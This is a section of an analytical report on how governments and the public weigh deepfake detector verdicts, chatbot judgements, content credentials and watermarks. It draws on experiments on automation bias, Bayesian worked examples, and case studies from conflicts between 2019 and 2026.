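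The planners reportedly let a vivid news report outweigh accurate written ones, and nothing in the account suggests that they had a detector's verdict to follow or reject. Even a fuller account would describe misplaced trust in a video rather than in a detector. An exercise on automation bias would have given the planners a detector's verdicts, some of them wrong, and counted how often they accepted them.

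In terms of Bayes' rule, planners who trust a video too much start with too low an estimate that it is fake, while those who trust a detector too much give its result too large a likelihood ratio. Suppose the accurate reports justify an 80% chance that the video is fake, but the planners put it at 10% because the footage is convincing. A detector then flags the video. If the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos, the planners' estimate rises from 10% to 47%, so they still think the video is slightly more likely to be genuine. Had they started from 80%, the flag would have raised their estimate to 97%.

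A detector would help these planners, but taking the written reports seriously would help them more, raising their estimate that the video was fake to 80% before anyone ran the test. If the detector had passed the fake, its error would have added to their neglect of the reports, and their estimate would have fallen from 10% to about 2%. The company's case for detection is strongest when nobody has reports to compare with the video, but the planners in its own exercise had them.

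### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose an officer would approve a strike 20% of the time without advice, 50% of the time on an AI's recommendation and 60% of the time on a colleague's. An experiment that compares the AI with the colleague, as *Black Box Warfare* does, would find aversion to the AI. An experiment that compares the AI with no advice, like Tao's, would find that the AI had a strong influence, which researchers might call bias. The same officer could produce both results, because people can prefer human advice and still rely too much on a machine's.

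The tasks also differed in how easily participants could check the AI's advice. The cadets could compare three visible features with a guide, and they seldom adopted the AI's mistakes. Tao's participants had to weigh 25 indicators in under two minutes, and almost a third of those with the reliable AI struck first. The studies' participants and measures differ too much to isolate the effect of the task, but the results are consistent with earlier findings that people rely more on advice that is hard to check, and a single video is usually harder to check than an aircraft's tail.

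High stakes do not have a consistent effect. The Israeli personnel grew warier of the AI as the likely civilian harm increased, which fits the idea that people avoid algorithms when a mistake would be grave. But Tao's participants, who were deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike, launched more often with a reliable AI, although about two-thirds of that group still refused. In Romeo and Conti's review, high stakes seemed to make little difference. All of these stakes were imaginary, and an officer who knows that nobody will die may be bolder than usual, or more careful about how a researcher will see the answer.

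None of the experiments tested people of the rank that would decide whether to respond to a doubtful video. The NATO planners came closest, but their exercise has the least data. West Point graduates begin as second lieutenants, and Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly junior personnel do it. They argue that the public is often a good stand-in for elites, at least while elites lack long experience with AI. That may hold for someone working alone with an AI system. A minister, however, hears a conclusion from an adviser, often without knowing that a machine produced it, and so cannot discount it for that reason. If soldiers do discount AI relative to colleagues, a detector's verdict may gain weight simply because an officer repeats it.

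Whether advice favours force or restraint may matter as much as its source. The Israeli personnel were deciding whether to approve strikes, so doubting the AI meant holding fire. A deepfake detector's verdict can favour either, depending on the video. If the footage shows an enemy attack, "genuine" favours a response and "fake" favours waiting. If it shows an enemy commander ordering a retreat, "genuine" favours holding fire and "fake" suggests that the danger remains.

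Officers who are wary of machines that recommend force might accept a detector's verdict of "fake" too easily when the footage shows an attack, and so ignore a real one. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This would strengthen the tendency, since an official who wrongly waits because of a detector's advice may feel less responsible than one who wrongly strikes. Someone who already wants to retaliate could instead be inclined to accept a verdict of "genuine".

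In the aircraft experiments, the AI could call a plane friendly or hostile, but the published comparisons combine the two kinds of advice. A direct test would show officers the same videos with the same detector verdicts and vary only whether believing the verdict meant striking or holding fire.

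## Case reports of detector verdicts in recent conflicts

During several wars and political crises since 2019, people have publicly disputed whether a picture or recording was genuine, and journalists have reported detectors' verdicts in some of these disputes. These cases show how people use a verdict once it becomes public, which the experiments did not test, but they are too few and too unusual to give an error rate.

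### The photograph of a burned child, October 2023

In the days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the official X (formerly Twitter) accounts of Israel and its prime minister's office published a photograph of a charred body, which Israel described as a baby's. AI or Not, a free online detector, labelled the photograph as AI-generated. The digital forensics specialist Hany Farid found no sign that it was, according to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*.

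People who thought the photograph was a forgery used the detector's label as proof. *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (The New York Times, 2023) describes one post with a screenshot of the result that drew more than 21 million views before it came down. The company then corrected its finding to "inconclusive", explaining that the picture had been compressed and altered to hide identifying details. A detector might make the same mistake when a publisher obscures a victim's face out of decency.

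Several AI specialists eventually concluded that the file had probably been made without AI, but by then the doubts had spread widely. Their conclusion did not establish who the victim was or how they had died. Nor did it support the separate claim by Israel and President Joe Biden that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies. The White House fully withdrew that claim, and Israel partly withdrew it.

Another dispute from the same war could be settled without a detector. Some users claimed that a news conference by the director of a bombed Gaza hospital was AI-generated, but several people had filmed it from different positions, and a forger would have had to make all the versions consistent.

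### The US boat strike, September 2025

On 2 September 2025 President Donald Trump posted a video of a speedboat exploding at sea and said that US forces had killed 11 Venezuelan drug traffickers. Reuters reported the same day that its initial check with a manipulation detection tool had shown no evidence of manipulation and that verification was continuing (Stewart, Ali and Holland, 2025).

Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, used a chatbot rather than a detector to assess Trump's video of a strike on suspected drug smugglers. Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump's Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* reports that he wrote on X that the video was AI-made and posted what seems to be an answer from Google's Gemini. The answer rated AI generation as highly likely because the explosion resembled a simplified animation, the water looked stylised, and the picture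 carried a watermark and the word "UNCLASSIFIED". These are poor reasons, because the US military puts that word on footage it releases and a compressed video of a distant boat usually lacks detail. The last item on the list was a demand that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, stop encouraging war, so Ñáñez had presumably mixed his own words with the chatbot's. Interior Minister Diosdado Cabello also told state television that the footage appeared to be AI-generated.

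The strongest evidence against the ministers came from people who knew the dead. Relatives and neighbours in the town the boat had left the night before confirmed to journalists from El Pitazo, an independent Venezuelan outlet, that 11 men had died. Guardian Media, a news company in Trinidad and Tobago, reported this and quoted the cybersecurity expert Daren Dhoray, who said that a real video could test as AI-generated if someone had run it through an AI tool, and that nobody could be sure without the original file. Dhoray was right about the file, but a government deciding how to respond would mainly need to know whether the attack had happened, and the relatives could answer that. Their accounts took longer to arrive than the detector's result, which was available within hours. Neither the result nor the video could show whether the men were traffickers.

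### Netanyahu's videos, March 2026

Rumours of Benjamin Netanyahu's death had been circulating for several days when he gave a televised press briefing on 12 March 2026. A blurry still seemed to show six fingers on one hand, and people took this as proof that Israel was hiding his death behind an AI double. The apparent extra finger was part of his palm, but X's chatbot, Grok, told users the next day that the picture showed a classic sign of AI.

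On 15 March Netanyahu posted the café video, in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026), an AFP article, reports that one detection tool rated it 96.9% AI-generated and that others reached the opposite conclusion. A post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* gave a figure of 78.9%, apparently for the same clip. Deccan Herald's *Benjamin Netanyahu's latest 'I am what' video sparks dead or alive debate* reproduces Grok's answer that it was "100% sure" the clip was a deepfake. For *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chowdhury (2026) had the clip examined through WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video evidence. WITNESS passed it to three independent teams.

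| Who or what assessed the café video | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool in the AFP report | 96.9% AI-generated |
| Figure in a post on X | 78.9% likely AI-generated |
| Grok | "100% sure" it was a deepfake |
| GetReal Security | No sign of AI |
| Northwestern University researchers | Mixed |
| Three teams working through WITNESS | No significant evidence of AI; very likely authentic |

Some of the three teams' tools flagged parts of the picture, such as inconsistent pixels around the coffee cup. The experts attributed the pixels to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and the blurred background and smooth skin to a phone's portrait mode. Both explanations are plausible, and tests of his gaze and facial movements supported them. But an analyst who had already decided that a forged clip was genuine could explain away a correct flag the same way, so such explanations need support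 from evidence outside the file.

On the day the video appeared, Reuters found that the café's interior matched older pictures and that the café's own posts from that Sunday showed the visit, according to CP24's *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. Sceptics also claimed that a screen on the counter displayed the year 2024. Tuquero reports that the Northwestern researchers found the screen showed 2026.

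The verdicts against the video mostly served people who already thought Netanyahu was dead. Mediaweek's *Why Netanyahu released a proof of life video* describes posts that shared screenshots from a detection tool as evidence. It adds that Iranian state media, the only news source for many Iranians during an internet blackout, had aired some of the conspiracy theories. On the day of the café visit, Iran's state news agency reported that the Revolutionary Guards had vowed to kill Netanyahu if he was still alive. These accounts do not link the vow to a detector.

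The doubts continued long after the checking. Netanyahu posted a second video on 16 March, and X users attached a Community Note (a correction that users write and rate) calling it fake because a ring seemed to vanish from his finger. Chowdhury thinks video compression or dropped frames caused the ring to seem to vanish. A third video, with the US ambassador, followed on 17 March. Netanyahu later opened a live press conference with the words "I am alive", and IBTimes UK's *Is Netanyahu Alive?* says the speculation lasted for weeks.

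Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told Chowdhury that it takes much less evidence to prove that a random TikTok clip is AI-made than to prove the same of a video on an official government account. Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a government would publish a fabricated video of its own prime minister. If the tool that gave 96.9% was perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the files were fake, its score is about 31 times as likely for a fake video as for a genuine one, which raises the 1% to 24%. The video would still probably be genuine, even with this generous assumption about the tool. An official who suspected that Israel was hiding a death would start above 1% and have more reason to look at the café's photographs.

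### The graves at Minab, March 2026

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said around 170 people were killed, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*).

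The reported machine verdicts in this case came from chatbots. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* (2026), Gemini and Grok said the photograph showed an unrelated disaster in Turkey or Indonesia. They made a different mistake from the diaspora accounts, treating the picture as real but putting it in the wrong country. Researchers confirmed the site by comparing the photograph with satellite imagery and other pictures. The database dates the chatbots' error to 17 March, more than two weeks after the strike.

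Fabricated pictures of the same event were also circulating. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that an image of people leaning over body bags at the children's funeral, which the British MP Zarah Sultana had shared, was fake. AFP judged that a photograph of a child's bloodstained backpack, which an official Iranian account had posted, was very likely AI-generated. Even if a detector had correctly flagged the backpack image, an official would have been wrong to treat the flag as evidence that nobody had bombed the school. People also make fake pictures of real events, so a fake picture is only weak evidence that an event didn't happen.

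### The video of Gabon's president, January 2019

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had not appeared in public for several months when a video of him giving a stilted, expressionless address raised suspicions that it was a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup in January 2019. None of the accounts mentions a detector, so this is a case of suspicion without a tool's verdict.

Sources also disagree about whether the Bongo video was real. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) states that the military believed it was fake and that Bongo later confirmed it was real. Byman and colleagues consider its authenticity unclear and suggest that Bongo may simply have been ill. Bongo's confirmation is not strong evidence that the video was real, because a president who had survived a coup attempt would have called it genuine whether or not it was.

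It is also uncertain how much the deepfake theory mattered. If the soldiers thought Bongo was too ill to govern, a real video of him barely able to move his face would have supported that view as much as a fake one. A detector's finding that the video was real might therefore have changed nothing. A live appearance before people who could question him would have helped.

### Fakes of Zelensky, a US spokesman and a Sudanese commander

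In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video on a Ukrainian news website appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his country to lay down its arms. It spread quickly on Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte. Many viewers mocked it as too crude to be real, and Zelensky's office immediately disowned it, noting that it had warned of such a deepfake before the war. Byman and colleagues report no detector verdict on the video, and none was needed to identify it as fake.

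The warning worked by making people think, before any surrender video appeared, that such a video was more likely to be fake. Ukraine could accept the risk, noted earlier, that wary soldiers would ignore a genuine order, because the president's office was able to respond at once. If an attack had cut off a leader's communications, the soldiers would have had only the warning to help them.

The second fake appeared in 2024, one day after the United States changed its policy on Ukraine's use of weapons against Russia. The video seemed to show the State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, calling a Russian city a fair target. The lip movements were poor and the colour of Miller's clothes changed, but a representative of Russia's Human Rights Council responded as if the video were real, and the state news agency reported the comments, according to Colman in *How a Deepfake of a U.S. Official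 Could Impact Election Season*. Colman runs Reality Defender, the company that made the fakes for the NATO exercise, but gives no detector's score for the video.

The Russian official may have believed the video or may just have found it useful. A detector's flag would have helped only if the official believed it. Anyone who wanted to check the clip could have compared it with the State Department's published record of its briefings.

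A correct label can be lost as a recording spreads, as happened in Sudan's civil war. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes an AI recording made in March 2024 in which the paramilitary commander known as Hemedti seemed to plot with civilian politicians. Its first audience learned that it was AI-made, but other people later shared it as authentic, and so did national television.

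### Chatbots as detectors

A purpose-built detector and a chatbot work differently when used to check whether a video is fake. The detector applies one fixed calculation to the file. The same version normally gives the same file the same score, whatever the caption, so testers can measure its error rates. A chatbot generates a plausible reply from everything it receives, which may include the user's wording, the post's text, other people's replies and web search results, as well as the picture. Its reply can change from one request to the next.

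During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab collected Grok's answers to repeated requests to verify an AI-generated video of a bombed airport in Tel Aviv. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that in 31% of the answers from before a Community Note appeared, Grok accepted the video as showing real damage at the airport. Other answers mentioned text reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in the picture was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

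Grok's accuracy improved after the Community Note appeared because it began citing the note, so at least part of its verdict came from what other people had written rather than from the video. This helped when the note was right. But X users attached an incorrect Community Note to Netanyahu's second video, and a chatbot that cites such a note repeats the error and makes it seem more authoritative.

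Grok gave a similar reason for its certainty about the café clip: the original post described it as unreleased AI technology. A chatbot that takes its verdict from the caption will give the same verdict on a genuine video and a fake one with that caption, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An official who read the post and then asked Grok would count the post twice. In the boat strike case, too, one of Grok's answers cited the Venezuelan officials' claim that the video was fake.

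Chatbots also make mistakes about where a picture comes from, which forensic detectors do not try to determine. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* describes a journalist's July 2025 photograph of a malnourished child in Gaza. Grok dated it to 2016, and social media users then repeated that the child was in Yemen. An analyst can use a chatbot's suggestion as a lead and check it by looking for an earlier copy of the picture, but no such copy supported this claim.

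Purpose-built tools did better in some of these disputes. *Siwei Lyu's Lab Tools Help Debunk Fake Netanyahu Video*, from the University at Buffalo, reports that the lab's DeepFake-o-Meter gave a high probability that both the picture and sound were synthetic in a video supposedly showing Netanyahu's death. Reuters' tool was apparently right about the boat. But AI or Not, also purpose-built, was wrong about the burned child. The advantage of such tools is that a government can measure how often they are wrong on comparable footage. It could in principle do the same for a chatbot by repeating every question many times with different captions. Chatbots have improved since these episodes, and a current one might pass such a test, but a minister can't learn its error rate from a single answer.

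### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The lie becomes easier to believe as people come to think that fakes are common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to express the dividend as the probability a reasonable viewer would still give to a genuine recording being fake after it has passed a detector, if it has no signed record of its origin. With the detector from the hospital example, that probability is 5% if viewers think one video in five is fake, and 18% if they think half are. A politician can therefore benefit just by persuading people that fakes are common, without saying anything about the recording itself.

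A detector that wrongly flags a genuine video as fake helps a liar far more, because viewers who saw a 20% chance that the video was fake would now put it at 67%. A liar who can try many tools has a good chance of getting such a result. If ten tools each flagged 10% of genuine videos and erred independently, at least one would flag a given genuine video 65% of the time. Real tools share some mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but three of the five products in NewsGuard's test wrongly flagged genuine war pictures.

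A screenshot of a detector's verdict is weaker evidence if the person sharing it may have tried several tools. Someone who tried ten such tools would almost always get at least one flag on a fake, but would also get one on 65% of genuine videos. The flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and raises a 20% estimate that the video is fake only to 28%. Viewers who assume that the person used one tool will raise the same estimate to 67%. The 96.9% figure for the café video, which circulated without the contrary results, is probably an example of this selective reporting. A government can avoid the mistake by choosing its detector before a crisis and treating any score from an interested party as selected to persuade.

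In a small experiment from early 2024, politicians benefited from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, along with the allegation that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also leaned about 0.9 points further towards thinking the video was manipulated, on another seven-point scale.

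Grohmann and colleagues estimate that the belief that someone had manipulated the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in reputation (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest may reflect the harm that apologising does to a politician's reputation, since it admits the problem. The experiment had no group that read a plain denial or no statement, so it cannot show how much the word "deepfake" added.

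An earlier and much larger series of American experiments did include a group that read no response. Politicians gained support by falsely dismissing a written report of a scandal, but dismissing a video raised support in only one of four comparisons, when they blamed their opponents for the supposed fake. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that many participants already knew the videos, which could have made the denials less convincing, whereas the German participants in their own study were mostly seeing the American politicians for the first time. The two sets of results are compatible if lying about a video wins more support than confessing, but not reliably more than staying silent.

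Familiarity may also explain why many people in Sudan rejected a false claim that a recording was AI-made. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol made this claim about a leaked recording of him and two associates. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement on X and found that 1.9% accepted his claim and 91.4% expressed distrust. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, and others pointed to Ardol's reputation. The most-liked replies to a disliked politician are not a fair sample of Sudanese opinion, and the argument about what AI cannot do is much weaker now. But a foreign government may be easier to deceive than the people who live there, because it knows less about the speaker, the slang and the place.

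Leaders on several sides of the Iran war had reasons to seek the liar's dividend. According to Chopra, Trump wrote that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning and that the pictures were AI-generated. Some pictures of that kind were fake. An AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing had more than 12 million views when a Community Note appeared, about a day after the video's release. Such fakes make a sweeping denial more credible, and that denial also applies to any genuine footage of a fire.

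### Force, and the cases that reach the public

No case described here shows a government using force because of a detector's verdict. The boat strike came before anyone tested the video, and Venezuela used the chatbot's answer to accuse Washington of lying. There is no sign that the soldiers who tried to overthrow Gabon's government had a detector. Russia responded to the Miller video with a statement. The officials who used machine verdicts, or pictures that a machine could have tested, were arguing publicly for positions they seem to have already held.

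The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. An intelligence agency that ran a detector on a strike video would not publish the result, and if the result had helped cause or prevent an attack, the decision would probably stay secret for years. The public record contains even less evidence about the more immediate danger that an office discarded a correct warning or a real appeal for help because a tool had flagged the file as fake.

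Publicity also biases the set of known cases. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Minab photograph rests on one newspaper article, and a similar collection run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, gathers its incidents automatically from news reports. Journalists are more likely to write about a detector that contradicts a famous photograph than about one that correctly passes it. The DeepFake-o-Meter's success became known partly through its own university's website. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often detectors are wrong, though forgeries that nobody has exposed have the opposite effect.

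AFP had published more than 500 debunks of false claims about the Iran war by 1 April 2026. Between a fifth and a quarter of them, or at least 100, involved AI, but only a handful of those became known for a detector's verdict. Even a full list of detector results for these items could not be used to calculate a false positive rate, because AFP's debunks cover false claims and so leave out most genuine footage.

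The well-known cases were also unusually easy to settle. The café had regular customers, staff and an older video of its interior, and satellites could photograph the cemetery. Early in the Gaza war, the Israeli military released a recording of what it described as an intercepted conversation between two Hamas members, and some listeners called it fabricated. The New York Times, the BBC and CNN reported that they had not verified it. Investigators can't check a recording of two voices by matching a building or reading a till. Yet intercepted conversations are among the evidence that governments are most likely to have to judge in a crisis.

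## Technical audits and field tests of content credentials and watermarks

A detector looks for traces that a forger failed to remove. In a provenance system, the camera, editing program or AI generator attaches to the file a record that anyone can check later. The non-profit Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard for these records, Content Credentials. Its leading members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC.

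### How a Content Credential works

Suppose a reporter films an air strike with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera computes a hash of the recording, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file even slightly.
2. It writes a manifest, which contains the hash and statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time and any use of AI.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. It also attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to this signer.
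4. If the reporter crops the clip in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed entry to the history.
5. Anyone who receives the file can run it through a verifier, which recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted certificates.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two successful results. "Valid" means that the record is intact and nobody has altered the file, but the signer may not be on the C2PA Trust List. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on the list. Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026) explains that people can issue certificates to themselves, so a "valid" result alone gives little reason to believe what the signer claims.

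If every check succeeds, whoever controls the key signed this exact file and nobody has changed it since. That does not make the content true, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of these methods. For example, the Israeli military released a recording that it described as an intercepted call between Hamas members. A signature could have proved that the file came from the military, but nobody doubted that. The dispute was about whether the two voices were real.

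Content credentials can sometimes catch misleading footage that deepfake detectors cannot. After US forces seized Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, people shared genuine videos of an Iranian attack on Israel, a troop exercise in Miami and a 2024 Venezuelan protest as footage of the operation, heise reported. A perfect deepfake detector would have passed all of them, but a trusted credential with the date of filming would have shown that they were older.

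### The Nikon camera that signed a fake

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault eight days later. The photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign a picture taken with an uncertified camera. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), in the following weeks he generated an AI image of a pug flying an airliner, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and used a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it signed. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image, and online verifiers accepted its signature.

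Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, but cameras that had not since connected to its cloud service could still sign images. The verifiers had code to check whether a certificate had been revoked, but did not run it by default, so they kept accepting the pug image. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed. He asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic, and the tools may have changed since September 2025.

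The gap partly reflects a design choice. C2PA lets a signer obtain proof, when it signs, that its certificate is in good standing, so the recipient does not have to check later. This helps people verify files offline, but the proof cannot reflect a flaw discovered after signing. A government that relies on a signed video should therefore check the certificate's status again on the day it decides.

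Nikon also told its customers that they could no longer use credentials from that period as proof of provenance. Real photographs lost this proof along with the fake image of the pug, so a revoked credential is weak evidence that a picture is fake.

### Watermarks and the images of Maduro

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. An AI generator can make tiny changes to an image's pixels that people can't see but a matching decoder can find. Google's version, SynthID, marks material made with Google's AI products. Unlike a forensic detector, SynthID's decoder looks for a signal that Google deliberately put there.

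Fact-checkers used SynthID within hours of Maduro's capture. The most widely shared picture showed him between two US Drug Enforcement Administration agents. It looked like a photograph of a television screen, which makes AI harder to detect. But SynthID found Google's watermark in a clearer copy, according to the European Broadcasting Union's fact-check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. It also found watermarks in every picture of a separate Instagram series, with very high confidence and over large areas.

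The result for the first picture was less clear, because the watermark appeared only in small areas. The EBU attributed this to an added date stamp and artificial graininess, which is plausible, but a genuine photograph with a small AI edit could produce the same result. Other evidence showed that the picture was fake. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, reports that the analyst Tal Hagin traced it to an X user who wrote on 5 January, two days after the watermark result was available, that he had made it with AI. Photographs of Maduro in custody also showed him in different clothes and with different escorts.

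PolitiFact obtained its own watermark result by giving uncropped copies to Gemini. Chatbots have been unreliable at telling whether pictures are real, but here Gemini could report a watermark check instead of relying on the picture's appearance. An official who receives a chatbot's verdict should ask whether it is based on a watermark check or on appearance.

PolitiFact judged several videos of cheering Venezuelans to be AI-made without mentioning a watermark. It cited flags with the wrong number of stars and a girl who vanished in the background.

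### What a found or missing mark is worth

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one, as the likelihood ratio shows. Suppose 30% of the fakes in circulation carry a readable Google watermark and the decoder wrongly detects a watermark in 1 of every 10,000 genuine videos. The table shows this case and several variations, all with invented figures, for a video with a 20% chance of being fake before the check.

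| Result | Fakes that give this result | Genuine videos that give it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 | 99.9% |
| Watermark found, and 1% of genuine videos have had a minor edit with Google's AI | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| No watermark found | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 15% |
| No watermark found, and the forger probably avoided Google's tools | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | 20% |
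| No credential on a clip from social media | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 21% |
| No credential on a file direct from a ministry that signs 90% of its videos | 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 71% |

The second row shows the main way a detected watermark can mislead. The watermark shows that Google's AI processed the file, but not whether it invented the scene or only brightened it. Young and colleagues describe an opponent who deliberately makes a trivial change to a genuine photograph with an AI tool so that the tool marks it. A verifier that reports only "AI-generated or modified" would then help discredit a real picture. They recommend showing where the edit is, with a small copy of the original, so that people can judge whether the edit matters.

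An opponent can avoid a watermark more easily than forge one. Many open-source generators add none, and researchers have removed invisible watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality. A leaked clip may lack a credential because the person who filmed it wanted to stay hidden, and a clip from a social network may have lost its credential. In those cases, the missing watermark or credential should barely change a leader's estimate of whether the clip is real.

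Official advice on missing provenance records appears to conflict. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, warns that missing provenance "should not automatically make media less trustworthy", but C2PA's guidance tells users to treat such content cautiously. The last two rows of the table suggest when each is right. An unsigned clip on a social network is normal, but an unsigned file that supposedly came straight from a ministry that signs nearly everything is suspicious. To use a missing signature as evidence, a government has to know the other side's signing habits before the crisis.

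### What platforms do to the record

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether credentials survive posting. Its reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file carried a credential naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. Every platform removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to click to open.

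That was a single video in October 2025. The online publication Indicator ran larger audits of a slightly different question, whether platforms labelled AI content. In the first, it published 516 posts on five large platforms, which repeatedly failed to label them. In the second, in early 2026, it posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled in the second audit |
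|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Some failures came from the companies whose tools made the files. According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, Meta's image generator used a simpler metadata field instead of a Content Credential, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not appear to read that field.

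A platform could read a credential, display a label and still remove the credential from the copy that users download. An analyst who saves a clip from a social network may therefore have nothing to verify, and should ask for the original file. None of these tests used genuine footage from a camera that signs its recordings, though a government would most want those credentials to survive. A California law may change platforms' behaviour by requiring large ones, from January 2027, to keep standard provenance data where technically feasible.

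Few of the images that people question carry a content credential. Media Innovation (2026) reports that in 31,734 checks by the Japanese company Uravation's public image-checking tool, 5.8% of the images had C2PA data and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People chose which images to submit, so these figures do not describe the internet as a whole, but the files a government has doubts about may well be similar.

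Uravation also compared the records with its tool's scores, which were based on how the images looked. Only 39.9% of the images whose records mentioned generative AI scored 70 or more, the tool's range for "likely" AI. Some of the rest may have been photographs with small AI edits, which a visual check could reasonably pass. Even so, an analyst should read a file's record before running a detector, because the record takes seconds to check and, where it exists, often contains evidence of AI use that the detector misses.

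### Combining credentials, watermarks and fingerprints

Platforms remove credentials, so the standard allows two ways to recover them. A watermark can carry a reference number that points to a stored copy of the manifest. A fingerprint, a number computed from the content's appearance, can be matched to similar files in a database. C2PA calls the combination Durable Content Credentials.

To work out how far this combination can be trusted, Young and colleagues listed the possible results of the three checks, given known errors and attacks. Of the 60 sets of results they found, only 20 justified high confidence that the file and its record were unchanged. In all 20, either the file still had its credential and the hash matched, or a watermark led to a stored credential whose hash matched the file.

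The second situation helps when somebody has removed the credential but left the rest of the file unchanged. If a platform has also compressed the video, the hash will no longer match, and the watermark leads only to the record of an earlier version. An analyst could still compare that version with the clip by eye. Young and colleagues would show the public only the high-confidence results, to avoid misleading people, and give forensic investigators access to the rest.

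Their count assumes that a secure online service made the file and signed it. They do not think an ordinary offline camera or recorder can give high-confidence results unless the manufacturer builds in protected hardware. The owner of a personal computer can alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones are easier to protect because their operating systems can report whether someone has tampered with the signing program. A newer version of the standard lets certificates record how secure the signing device is, but C2PA has not yet decided how verifiers should show this to users.

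Young and colleagues expect hostile states to be able to undermine even the best versions of credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. The study's conclusion is more telling because Microsoft helped found C2PA and so has an interest in the standard's success. People might also rely too heavily on credentials, as they do on other aids that are usually right, but there seems to be no published experiment on how officials respond to a trusted credential on a false video.

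### Cameras, phones and governments that sign

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests, which began in June 2025, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon among the devices that can sign content. In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and verifies images from two of its professional cameras (Canon, 2026). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026). Most phones and cameras in use were made before any of this, and a witness to a strike will usually film with one of them.

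The clearest example from a defence ministry is the US Defense Department, whose public image and video service, DVIDS, displays Content Credentials. Digimarc, which supplied the watermarks, reports in *Safeguarding Public Trust Thanks to C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2025) that the US embassy in Guinea signs and watermarks the images it publishes. The NSA and its partners want defence contractors and national security systems to adopt credentials too. There appears to be no public count of the ministries that have adopted them.

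These examples concern a government's own releases, where credentials are probably most useful in a crisis. According to the NSA guidance, fakes of an official are harder to pass off as real if the official consistently signs recordings. Ukraine's president had to issue a statement disowning a forged surrender video. If the public had expected his addresses to be signed, the missing signature would have been another reason to doubt the forgery, but only if people checked for it or platforms displayed the result. C2PA's standard now covers live video, so a leader could sign an address as it goes out.

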